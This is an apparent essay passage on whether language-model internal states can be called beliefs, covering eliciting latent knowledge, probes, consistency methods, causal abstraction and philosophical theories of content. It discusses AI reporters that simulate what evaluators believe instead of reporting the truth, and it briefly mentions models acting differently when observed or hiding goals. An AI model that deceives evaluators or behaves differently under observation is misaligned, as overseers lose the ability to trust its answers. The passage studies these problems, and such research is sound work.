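Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem for an AI that knows more than the people questioning it. Their example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a plan of action, predicts what will happen, and outputs the footage the camera will record next. Under some plans, the footage would show a safe diamond because a thief had replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering to get the footage right, so in some sense it has the information people need.

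To get at this information, developers train a reporter, in effect an elaborate probe, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of those cases. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that concerns the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

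The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" on an ordinary day and "no" after a clumsy theft. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for a person to detect, and nobody can label those cases. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes in training, the human simulator matches the labels better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistakes.

### An impossibility theorem

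In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this argument. They model the world as a set of causally linked variables. An agent answers questions about these variables, and an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible in every kind of situation under consideration.

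Several assumptions should help the developers. The agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Even with these assumptions, training can go wrong in two ways.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers that the evaluator believes to be right. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of them. An agent that recognises the bug and answers honestly matches 980 labels, while one that predicts the engineer's opinion matches all 1,000. If the 20 mistakes were random slips, the agent could not predict them, so departing from the truth would not help it match more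 labels. The result also requires that an answer affects only the agent's reward.

The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour some agents over others when all are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal of giving the true answer with a goal of giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour where the evaluator is wrong.

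The conclusion is close to the premise, since a method that may produce any agent that does well in training may produce a bad one. The theorem also shows that the bad agent exists even with perfect feedback and shared concepts, so developers can't exclude it just by checking their labels more carefully.

The theorem does not cover training methods that favour honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a real training method might reliably produce honest agents before anyone could show that it does. The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it does not cover feedback based on the agent's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. But if that feedback came from a probe trained on human labels, the same question would arise about the probe.

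### Consistency without labels

If labels cause the problem, a method that doesn't use them might avoid it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced such a method, contrast-consistent search, which Levinstein and Herrmann later tested on LLaMA 30b. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

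In early tests across ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put questions with wrong answers before the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy held steady (82.1% before and 83.8% after). However, the method only separates answers into two groups and doesn't show which group is true, so they evaluated it using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

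A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the method perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Take a probe that gives h to the answer "yes" and 1 − h to the answer "no". The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the quantity that the method minimises is zero:

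(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments as well. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many probes identified the added word perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

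They got a similar result with a more realistic distraction, the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views about companies in general terms without giving her answer to each question. Almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on questions about companies, and did fairly well on other topics.

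They concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. A standard technique that finds the direction of greatest variation, without requiring any consistency, gave much the same predictions. The rescaling step in Burns and colleagues' method is meant to remove one such feature, the "yes" or "no" that ends the prompt. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

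Stronger logical requirements would exclude some rival properties. Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the structures that satisfy coherence, but it does so only where opinion is settled. Most people have no belief about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so they accept neither that statement nor its negation. A probe for accepted statements would score both near 0 and fail the consistency test. Unsettled questions can therefore provide evidence without labels, even when nobody knows the right answer.

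The laws of logic can't rule out a property that gives every question a definite answer, such as what an evaluator would say if forced to choose, provided the evaluator's answers are consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein also give the example of truth in some other possible world, which satisfies every law of logic. Ten logically independent statements can be labeled true or false in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, consistent ways, and only one of them matches the actual world.

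### What simplicity rules out

Since many properties fit the training inputs, the training method has to favour some over others. A preference for simplicity rules out most properties like grue. A linear probe can't read "true before 2030 and false afterwards" unless the model's activations already contain something close to that property. How simple a probe can be therefore depends on the activations, and a feature is simple to read if the model represents it prominently.

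The most prominent feature may be the wrong one. In the earlier example of a probe that inverts on negated statements, the general truth direction was G = (1, 0), the polarity-sensitive direction was P = (0, 2), and a true affirmative statement lay at G + P = (1, 2). To give that statement a score of 5, a probe along G needs weights (5, 0), of length 5, while a probe along G + P needs only (1, 2), of length 2.24. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the second probe, which scores false negated statements above true ones.

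Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty on complexity in the vault example. The penalty seems to favour a direct translator, which needs only to locate human concepts in the predictor, over a human simulator, which has to contain a model of human reasoning. However, the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows. If the simulator has a complexity of 100 units, the translator might have a complexity of 20 for a small predictor but 500 for a large one.

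They had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond and a translator can reuse that work. The advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough for a human simulator to answer quickly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

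These counterexamples describe what could happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can construct any plausible case where it fails, so their objections don't show that simplicity usually favours the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

### What wider data and interventions rule out

Wider data can help most when some people know more than others. In the vault example, a person could tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an observer and then label the result. The label separates the truth from what an observer would conclude, but it doesn't rule out a reporter that works out what the best-informed human could conclude from the same footage. If AI assistants improve people's understanding, the labels can cover harder cases, but they still don't rule out a reporter that matches this improved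 understanding. That reporter would miss an attack that relied on physics that neither the people nor their assistants knew.

Researchers could already run part of this test by fitting a probe to code that an ordinary engineer can check, then testing it on code where specialists have planted bugs too subtle for that engineer to catch. If the probe flagged those bugs, it could not be detecting what the ordinary engineer would conclude, though it might be detecting what a specialist would conclude.

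Variety in the training inputs helps only along the dimensions that vary. Cooney and colleagues used prompted lies with a broad range of motives, but every motive came from a prompt, and success on these lies did not carry over to trained lies.

Interventions can rule out properties that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. However, they can't separate properties that coincide on the statement a researcher edits. In Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test, the model would give the same bad advice if the state represented "accepted by experts", since experts also accept that umbrellas keep people dry. To tell whether the state represents truth or expert acceptance, researchers would have to intervene on a statement where the two differ, so they would again need to know of a case where the experts are wrong.

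Interventions could, however, distinguish the two reporters in the vault example without a label for any hard case. Researchers would change the part of the predictor's state that concerns the diamond and leave the actions and predicted footage unchanged. A direct translator's answer would change, while a human simulator's would stay the same. But the researchers would have to know which part of the state concerns the diamond, which is what the translator was meant to find. They could run the experiment in a small artificial world with a predictor they had built themselves, so that they knew what each variable stood for. This would show which kind of reporter ordinary training tends to produce there, though the result might differ for a large predictor that had learned its own concepts.

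## What should set the range of inputs over which a belief must hold?

Researchers who know which property a state is supposed to represent must still decide which inputs count when they check it. Consider a state in a language model that reads "true" for "Beijing is in China" and "false" for "Beijing is in Spain". Its readings are almost always right on affirmative sentences but almost always backwards on negated ones, so it also reads "true" for "Beijing is not in China". Whether it fits the role of a belief depends on how much of the range of inputs consists of negated sentences. There are at least six ways to choose the range, and several come from debates much older than language models.

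### Every input the system could receive

The strictest option requires a state to play its role on every input the system could receive. The best argument for it comes from a dispute about whether a rock can run a computer program.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that to have a mind is to carry out the right computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that this would make minds absurdly common, because every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving from one to the next. By his argument, a rock implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. With its conditions in the seven minutes labelled s₁ to s₇, Putnam defines a as "in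 s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

Putnam's definitions of a and b work like a decoder fitted to seven observations and never tested on new ones. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing a computation also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. If A leads to B in the automaton, the rock must go into b whenever it is in a, however it got there. Nothing in Putnam's construction suggests it would have done so if the weather had changed at 12:03. The automaton may also have rules for states that never came up, such as C leading to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. The rock matches only a trace of the automaton, which is the series of states the automaton passes through on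 one run. A videotape matches someone's life in the same way, but it would play the same scenes whatever happened around it.

Chalmers was writing about computation, but his argument also applies to belief, because a probe's training set is likewise a limited record of what a state did. By this standard, the Beijing state matches truth on affirmative sentences without representing it. For the state to represent truth, its reading would also have to be correct if someone added a "not".

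Adding more inputs doesn't help if the decoder is too flexible, as Chalmers shows with an early version of the definition of implementation. For example, one device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while an elaborate automaton tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Under that definition, the simple device counts as implementing the automaton if it also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial with enough positions. The record contains enough information to work out which state the automaton would be in, so the mapping does the computation that the device was supposed to do. Chalmers's remedy is to require separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the computation. Probes pose the same danger, because a powerful enough probe could do the sum itself even if the activations merely store the text "37 + 15 = 52".

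Some philosophers deny that unrealised possibilities matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces Putnam's claim with a weaker one, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers also discusses an argument by Tim Maudlin, in which someone blocks a connection in a part of the brain that happens to be inactive. This changes what the brain would have done but nothing it actually does, so it is hard to see how it could end an experience. The argument is stronger for consciousness than for belief, since what people believe usually has a lot to do with what they would say or do in other circumstances.

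The main objection to this option is that it is too strict. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. No human belief would pass a comparable test either, since drugs or a blow to the head can disrupt almost any of them. Chalmers allows for this by requiring the right transitions "in all (or perhaps most) situations", perhaps excluding extraordinary circumstances. But if every prompt has equal weight, a belief could hold in "most" situations and still fail on every meaningful sentence. Excluding extraordinary circumstances would still require deciding which inputs belong in the range. The argument about the rock shows that the range has to extend beyond the inputs anyone has tested, but it doesn't establish how far.

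### Many subject matters, for the sake of prediction

Herrmann and Levinstein choose a range that suits the interpreter's purposes. They require uniformity because a method that works only for the locations of cities can't be used to find out what a model believes about unsettled questions. They describe the condition as pragmatic. They want a representation that is useful to people as well as to the model, so they wouldn't count a state that played the role of belief inside a model in a way nobody could measure or interpret.

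They recommend starting with a much smaller range. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, assumes that the speakers are mostly right about them, and works outwards to topics like monetary policy. Their accuracy condition also starts with easy, settled questions, and uniformity would justify extending the method to harder ones.

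How a state can meet the uniformity condition depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. A researcher who probes only one layer may therefore find no uniform state, while one who uses a rule to choose the layer based on the sentence's structure may find one. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that better methods don't weaken the condition, because a method must still work across a wide range of domains.

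The Beijing state fails coherence as well as uniformity if researchers read it with a single linear probe. But suppose someone finds a second direction that marks "not", as Bürger and colleagues did, and builds a decoder that reverses the reading whenever a sentence contains "not". The new decoder is right on sentences with and without "not", and because it follows a systematic rule, it might recover the sort of uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind.

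One objection is that a model would then acquire beliefs when someone published the decoder. Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that their standard is for when it is useful to call a state a belief. They accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them. This reply is adequate for prediction, but less so for deciding whether a model lied. If a model gives a false answer in March and someone invents the decoder in June, whether the model lied can't depend on the invention. One could count every decoder anyone might ever invent, but some would be flexible enough to compute the answers themselves. The use condition partly prevents this, because it requires the model, and not just the decoder, to take account of the "not" when it answers.

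### The conditions under which training selected the state

Another approach is to look at how the state came to exist. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same instrument could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that what the column measures depends on its function. Some philosophers think that mental states get their functions from their history. Ruth Millikan's theory appeals to natural selection, and Nicholas Shea also counts learning from feedback. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, its function in frogs today is to carry that information, and a frog makes a mistake when the pattern occurs without a fly.

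Fred Dretske applied the idea to individual learning. Suppose a teacher trains a child to recognise dogs, in good light and with no foxes or stuffed toys around. By the end, some state in the child's brain has acquired the function of indicating dogs. If a fox at dusk triggers that state a week later, the child has mistaken a fox for a dog. The learning period fixes what the state represents, and the state can be right or wrong about anything that comes later.

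Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models is selective in the way such theories require. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions. A range drawn from training has the advantage of not depending on anyone's tools or purposes. It also allows for mistaken beliefs, as a theory of belief must.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for years before their usage settles, and arguably never stop learning. The objection seems to apply to models too, even though developers eventually stop changing the weights. Developers train models in stages, first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and the two stages may favour different states. Models also learn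 from the text of a conversation without any change to their weights.

Fodor also argued that a learning period doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If a fox had wandered past just before the training ended, it would have triggered the child's state, so the training fits "dog or fox" just as well as "dog". The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach "dog", because it was supposed to explain how thoughts get their content without assuming that anything already has content.

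Researchers may have fitted their probe only to affirmative sentences, but the language model learned from vast amounts of text that contained the word "not". Negated sentences were therefore familiar to the model, yet its training did not remove the probe's reversed readings on them.

Millikan and Karen Neander answer a similar objection about evolution by appealing to the cases that explain a trait's success. Suppose some rabbits inherit neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make them freeze. The neurons also fire at things that look like dogs, so one could say that evolution selected them for detecting dog look-alikes. Millikan and Neander reply that the rabbits survived because they avoided dogs, since mere look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Critics answer that the same reasoning might favour a vaguer content, such as "predator of a certain kind".

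Researchers could investigate this for the Beijing state by removing it from copies of the model saved throughout training and seeing where the predictions get worse. If the state helped mainly where the next words depended on whether a claim was true, its function is to track truth, and its readings of negated sentences are mistakes. If it helped wherever "Beijing" and "China" occurred together, whether or not the sentence was true, its function is to track association. Its reading of "Beijing is not in China" would then be correct, because the two names are closely associated.

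Critics have also objected that these theories rule out thoughts in Swampman, an imaginary being that forms by chance and has no ancestors or learning history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses this case. On these theories, two language models with identical weights could also represent different things if their training histories differed, even though they would behave identically on every input. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use a model's beliefs to predict its behavior.

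### The uses to which people put the system

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes basing an AI system's functions on its present use instead of its training history. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component's function is then whatever it does to help the system perform its deployment function.

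Engineers rarely know what the components of a neural network do, but on this proposal their intentions can still give those components functions. The proposal's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming the plates, so forming them is the minerals' function.

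On this account, a component misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it has the function of carrying. Suppose a law firm uses the model with the Beijing state to check claims about contracts, and the state helps the model answer correctly by carrying information about whether the claims are true. If the model reads "The supplier is not liable" and the state gets the truth value backwards, the state misrepresents. This error does not arise at another firm that uses the same model only to check affirmative statements generated from a table.

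Under this proposal, what a state represents can depend on who uses the model, just as a mercury column can measure temperature in one instrument and pressure in another. Some people will object to that dependence, but they would have to object to it in the mercury column too. The proposal also fits how interpretability researchers work, since they mostly want to explain and prevent failures in the tasks people give a model now, whatever the state did during training.

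The proposal has a more serious problem with states that nobody wants a model to have. Developers would like to know whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, or remembers a goal it is hiding. People don't deploy models to do either, so these states may have no deployment function, in which case the proposal would give them no content. A defender could reply that such a state may also help with ordinary work. For example, a model that can tell an exam question from a customer's question can give each the right kind of answer. But this reply wouldn't cover a state whose only effect is to help the model conceal something.

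It is also doubtful whether deployment functions could give a model beliefs as opposed to representations. A red octagon means "stop" because people have agreed to use it that way, but a person's thoughts don't seem to need anyone's agreement to have their content. If a model's states get their content from users' intentions, they are more like road signs than thoughts in this respect.

### No single range

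Unlike all these approaches, Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, don't assume that a belief has one correct range. In one of their examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he tries but can't produce it. It would be misleading to say simply that Jack believes, or doesn't believe, that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden.

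Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table. Each row lists a situation and the information available to the person in it. Jack's table lists the fact about 23-H in the row for questions that supply a name, but nothing relevant in the row for questions that supply an apartment number.

Access tables like this can also describe contradictions. One witness might always pick thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but help a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second might pick beardless men from the line-ups but describe a bearded man to the artist. Both witnesses are confused, but an access table also records how they differ, so we can use it to predict what each will do next.

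For the model with the Beijing state, the table might have one row for affirmative questions and another for negated ones, with opposite information in each. But a probe alone can't fill in these rows, because access tables describe what information guides behaviour, whatever the mechanism. If the model correctly answers questions with "not" in them, the information is available in both situations, and only the state that the probe reads is limited. The second row would be needed when a model gives the same answer to a question and to its negation, as Yoon and colleagues found in many cases.

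The danger with access tables is that one can add a row for any question a model answers unexpectedly, so no failure would count against the table. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table needs enough rows to account for most of the behaviour, but few enough to describe it systematically. Suppose that two rows, one for affirmative and one for negated questions, correctly predict 940 of a model's 1,000 answers. A table with 1,000 rows would predict all of them, but only by listing them. A third row for double negatives would be worth adding if it accounted for most of the other 60. Deciding when to stop adding rows still takes judgement. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation models promising but a crude simplification.

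Elga and Rayo think belief takes more than having a piece of information in one row. They build on Eric Schwitzgebel's view that to believe something is to act and react in the ways that people regard as characteristic of believing it. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, who argues sincerely and skilfully that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements about job applicants are systematically racist. Calling her a believer in equality would lead us to expect the wrong behaviour on a hiring committee, and calling her a disbeliever would do the same in an argument. Calling her uncertain doesn't fit either, because she doesn't hesitate in either setting. Schwitzgebel calls her condition in-between belief. A model that asserts "Beijing is in China", draws sensible conclusions from it and then agrees that Beijing is not in China would be in a similar condition.

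In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo argue that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their states of mind more unified. Researchers could test whether models do this by comparing their answers to questions and their negations, with and without written reasoning. If reasoning removes the contradictions, the model can combine the separate pieces of information when it is allowed to reason.

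### Behaviour across varied settings

Friedman and Duede think researchers should find out how a language model behaves in many kinds of conversation before looking for internal states. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Researchers had to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to the model, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

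They also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A severe test of the Beijing state would use negated questions on which ignoring the "not" always produces the wrong answer. Asking a few more affirmative questions would not be severe, because a model that ignored "not" would pass.

In one study that Friedman and Duede cite, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read about the issue or debated it, both their stated opinions and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this is useful to know even if the models have no beliefs.

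Friedman and Duede acknowledge two weaknesses in their approach. A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, so researchers would need to include settings that it doesn't recognise as tests. And behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another. They regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue, because it keeps researchers from claiming more than they have tested. But the approach extends the range one setting at a time and gives no criterion for when that range is wide enough for a state to count as a belief.

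*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers a way to measure how far a belief extends. The researchers gave nine models cases in which some fact was unknown: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each kind had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts, some asking how likely the fact was and others asking for a decision that depended on it. The researchers then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers.

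Many of the decisions came with stated costs. For example, if missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as ordering a needless test, the model should order the test whenever z exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. With τ for this threshold, the formula for the chance of ordering the test is

log-odds(test) = α + β[log-odds(z) − log-odds(τ)]

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. If α is 0 and β is 2, a model orders the test 97% of the time when z = 0.6 and 16% of the time when z = 0.1. A larger β means the model follows the threshold more strictly.

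For the most capable models, this single number, z, predicted behaviour well. When the researchers inferred z from one set of answers and used it to predict the rest, they ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly. Accuracy remained high when they fitted the formula on two kinds of case and applied it to the third, or fitted it on two ways of describing the costs and applied it to another. Weaker models were much less predictable and tended to behave differently when the same decision was described as a bet. Replacing z with two numbers did not noticeably improve the predictions.

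Friedman and Duede worry that models may merely accept claims as the practical stakes require. In these results, one value of z predicted the capable models' decisions across different stakes, so those models behaved more as though they believed a claim than as though they accepted it to suit the stakes. The evidence is limited because the stakes were only sentences in a prompt.

The degree of belief also depended partly on the particular run of the model. In a separate experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. A belief inferred from one run may therefore not hold in another, even when the question is identical.

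The main limitation is that Smolin and Wilder set the range themselves by choosing the prompts. The prompts varied the decision and its downsides but didn't systematically test negation. Researchers could add questions such as "How likely is it that this player is not the werewolf?" If z is 0.8, the answer should be about 0.2. A model that ignored the "not" would output 0.8, and a single degree of belief would no longer predict its answers both with and without the "not".

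The test doesn't identify an internal state either, but it could help researchers look for one. On unsettled questions, for which they have no truth labels, they could train a probe to predict z instead.

### When is a misfit a mistake?

These approaches lead to different verdicts on the Beijing state:

| What sets the range | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | The state matches truth on some inputs but doesn't represent it | A principled reason to leave out negated sentences |
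| Many subject matters, for prediction | A single linear probe has found no unified belief | A systematic way of reading the state that also handles "not" |
| Selection in training | The state represents truth and is wrong about negated sentences | Evidence that it was useful in training for tracking something else |
| Present use | The state misrepresents negated sentences when people rely on the model to judge them | A use that involves only affirmative sentences |
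| Separate elicitation conditions | The model has the belief in some situations, or is in between | Correct answers to negated questions |
| Behaviour in varied settings | The probe's readings alone don't settle it | Answers that one degree of belief can, or can't, predict |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the backwards readings are mistakes. On a theory of functions, certain cases fix what the state represents, such as those where it was useful in training or is useful now. The state can then be right or wrong in other cases too. A failure in those other cases can be an error because it doesn't affect what the state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein instead take failures across a whole class of sentences to count against having found a belief at all.

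They leave room for false beliefs. Once researchers have a method that works across domains, they can use it to find where a model is systematically mistaken. A state that was right about negation in general but wrong about the capital of Australia could be a false belief about Australia. The dispute is therefore about failures that depend on a sentence's form rather than its subject.

The two verdicts call for different responses. If the state represents truth but gets negated sentences wrong, developers should retrain the model. If it isn't a unified belief, researchers should look for another state or a better way of reading this one, and retraining the model could waste effort.

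An intervention could help researchers decide. They would ask the model whether "Beijing is not in China" is true, then push the state's reading from "true" to "false" and see whether the answer changes. If the model wrongly answered "true" before the push and "false" after it, that would suggest that it relies on the state for the truth of the whole sentence, and that the original reading was a mistake. If the answer didn't change, the model would probably be relying on something else for negated sentences, and researchers should keep searching for a unified belief.

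The model might also answer "false" correctly before the push and "true" after it. This would suggest that the state represents the claim inside the negation, "Beijing is in China", and that the model applies the "not" in a later step. The reading would then have been correct, and the researchers should have compared it with that claim instead of the full negated sentence.

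## How close must the fit be, and can the range be measured instead of chosen?

Anyone who sets the range must also set a tolerance, because hardly any state fits a role perfectly over a sizeable range. Philosophers of science faced this problem long before anyone probed a language model. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective telling a roomful of people that X, Y and Z committed a murder. In his story, X was once the victim's business partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names, so the names can only mean "whoever did these things". If the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

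Lewis thought that words for mental states work the same way. The story here is the set of platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, perceptions and actions cause one another. A mental state is whatever occupies the role the platitudes give it.

### Near enough

Suppose the detective has made one small mistake and put Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37. The story is then strictly true of nobody. Lewis says the names should still refer to the three people who come nearest fitting it, if they come near enough and no other three come equally near. He calls such a trio a near-realisation, a notion he describes as "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". He gave no measure of how near is near enough, and 25 years later *Naming the Colours* (1997) still used the phrase "or near enough". Some cases are clear. Nothing comes anywhere near fitting the theory of phlogiston, the substance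 that chemists once thought burning things gave off, so "phlogiston" names nothing.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, suggests replacing the original theory with a slightly weaker one that every near-realisation satisfies exactly. This makes the tolerance part of the specification. For example, if a role has ten clauses, the weaker theory might require any nine of them.

But the weaker a theory is, the greater the risk that several things fit it. One direction in a model's activations might meet every clause except the third, and another might meet every clause except the seventh. Both would satisfy the weaker theory, though neither satisfies the original. Lewis held that a term with two equally good candidates names nothing, so a loose tolerance may leave researchers with too many candidates for a belief, just as a strict one may leave them with none. This seems harsh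 for a neural network, which may hold the same information in two places. A tie is more worrying when the candidates give different results on new inputs.

### How tolerance and range trade off

As in the earlier example of statements about cities and animals, changing the mix of inputs can change whether a state passes. Changing the range can therefore have the same effect as changing the tolerance. Suppose a state's reading is right on 99% of affirmative sentences and 45% of negated ones, and the tolerance is 10%, so it must be right on at least 90% of the range to pass. It passes if 90% of the range is affirmative (93.6% right) and fails on an even mix (72% right). Researchers who wanted it to pass could either make at least five sixths of the range affirmative or keep the even mix and raise the tolerance to 28%.

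The range can even decide which of two states counts as the belief. Suppose a second state is right on 92% of both kinds of sentence:

| Affirmative share of the range | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.6% | 92% |
| 87% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 72% | 92% |

In Lewis's terms, the first state is the nearest realisation on the first range, the two states tie on the second range, and the second state is the nearest on the third. Changing the mix of sentences by a few percentage points is enough to change which state "the model's belief" refers to.

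Researchers could avoid some of this by scoring each kind of sentence separately, which would show that the first state does worse than guessing on negated sentences. But they would have to know in advance which kinds to separate, and some may be less obvious than negation. They could instead work out the divisions from the model's behaviour.

### Swapping states between inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a simpler procedure. It starts with a high-level model, a short program that people can follow. For truth, the program might work out whether the statement is true, store the result as T, and answer "yes" if T is true. An alignment specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to T and which values of that part count as true.

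The test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a source input, such as "Beijing is in China", and copy the aligned state into a run on a base input, such as "Rome is in Spain". Copying T in the same way would make the program answer "yes" to the base input, so the alignment passes if the network also answers "yes". The swap therefore tests whether the network uses the state, which a probe's accuracy cannot establish.

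The result depends on the alignment, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate with a tiny network. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. Its two middle values are roughly

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first input's value from the source should make the answer "true". But if researchers align that input with h₁, they copy the value 0.60 and get a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The mistake is in the alignment, because h₁ and h₂ are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researchers undo the rotation,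 swap the first value and rotate back, the test succeeds. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns a suitable rotation from examples.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as the program predicts. In simplified notation, the definition in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), *Causal Abstraction*, is

IIA = Σ P(b, s) · 1[N(b ← s) = H(b ← s)]

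Here N(b ← s) is the network's output on base b with the state copied from source s, and H(b ← s) is the program's output after the corresponding copy. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. P(b, s) is the weight given to each pair of inputs, which the researcher must choose. IIA is therefore an average over a chosen range, like a probe's accuracy, except that the range consists of pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction also leaves open how to compare outcomes, which summary statistic to use, and where to put the cut-off.

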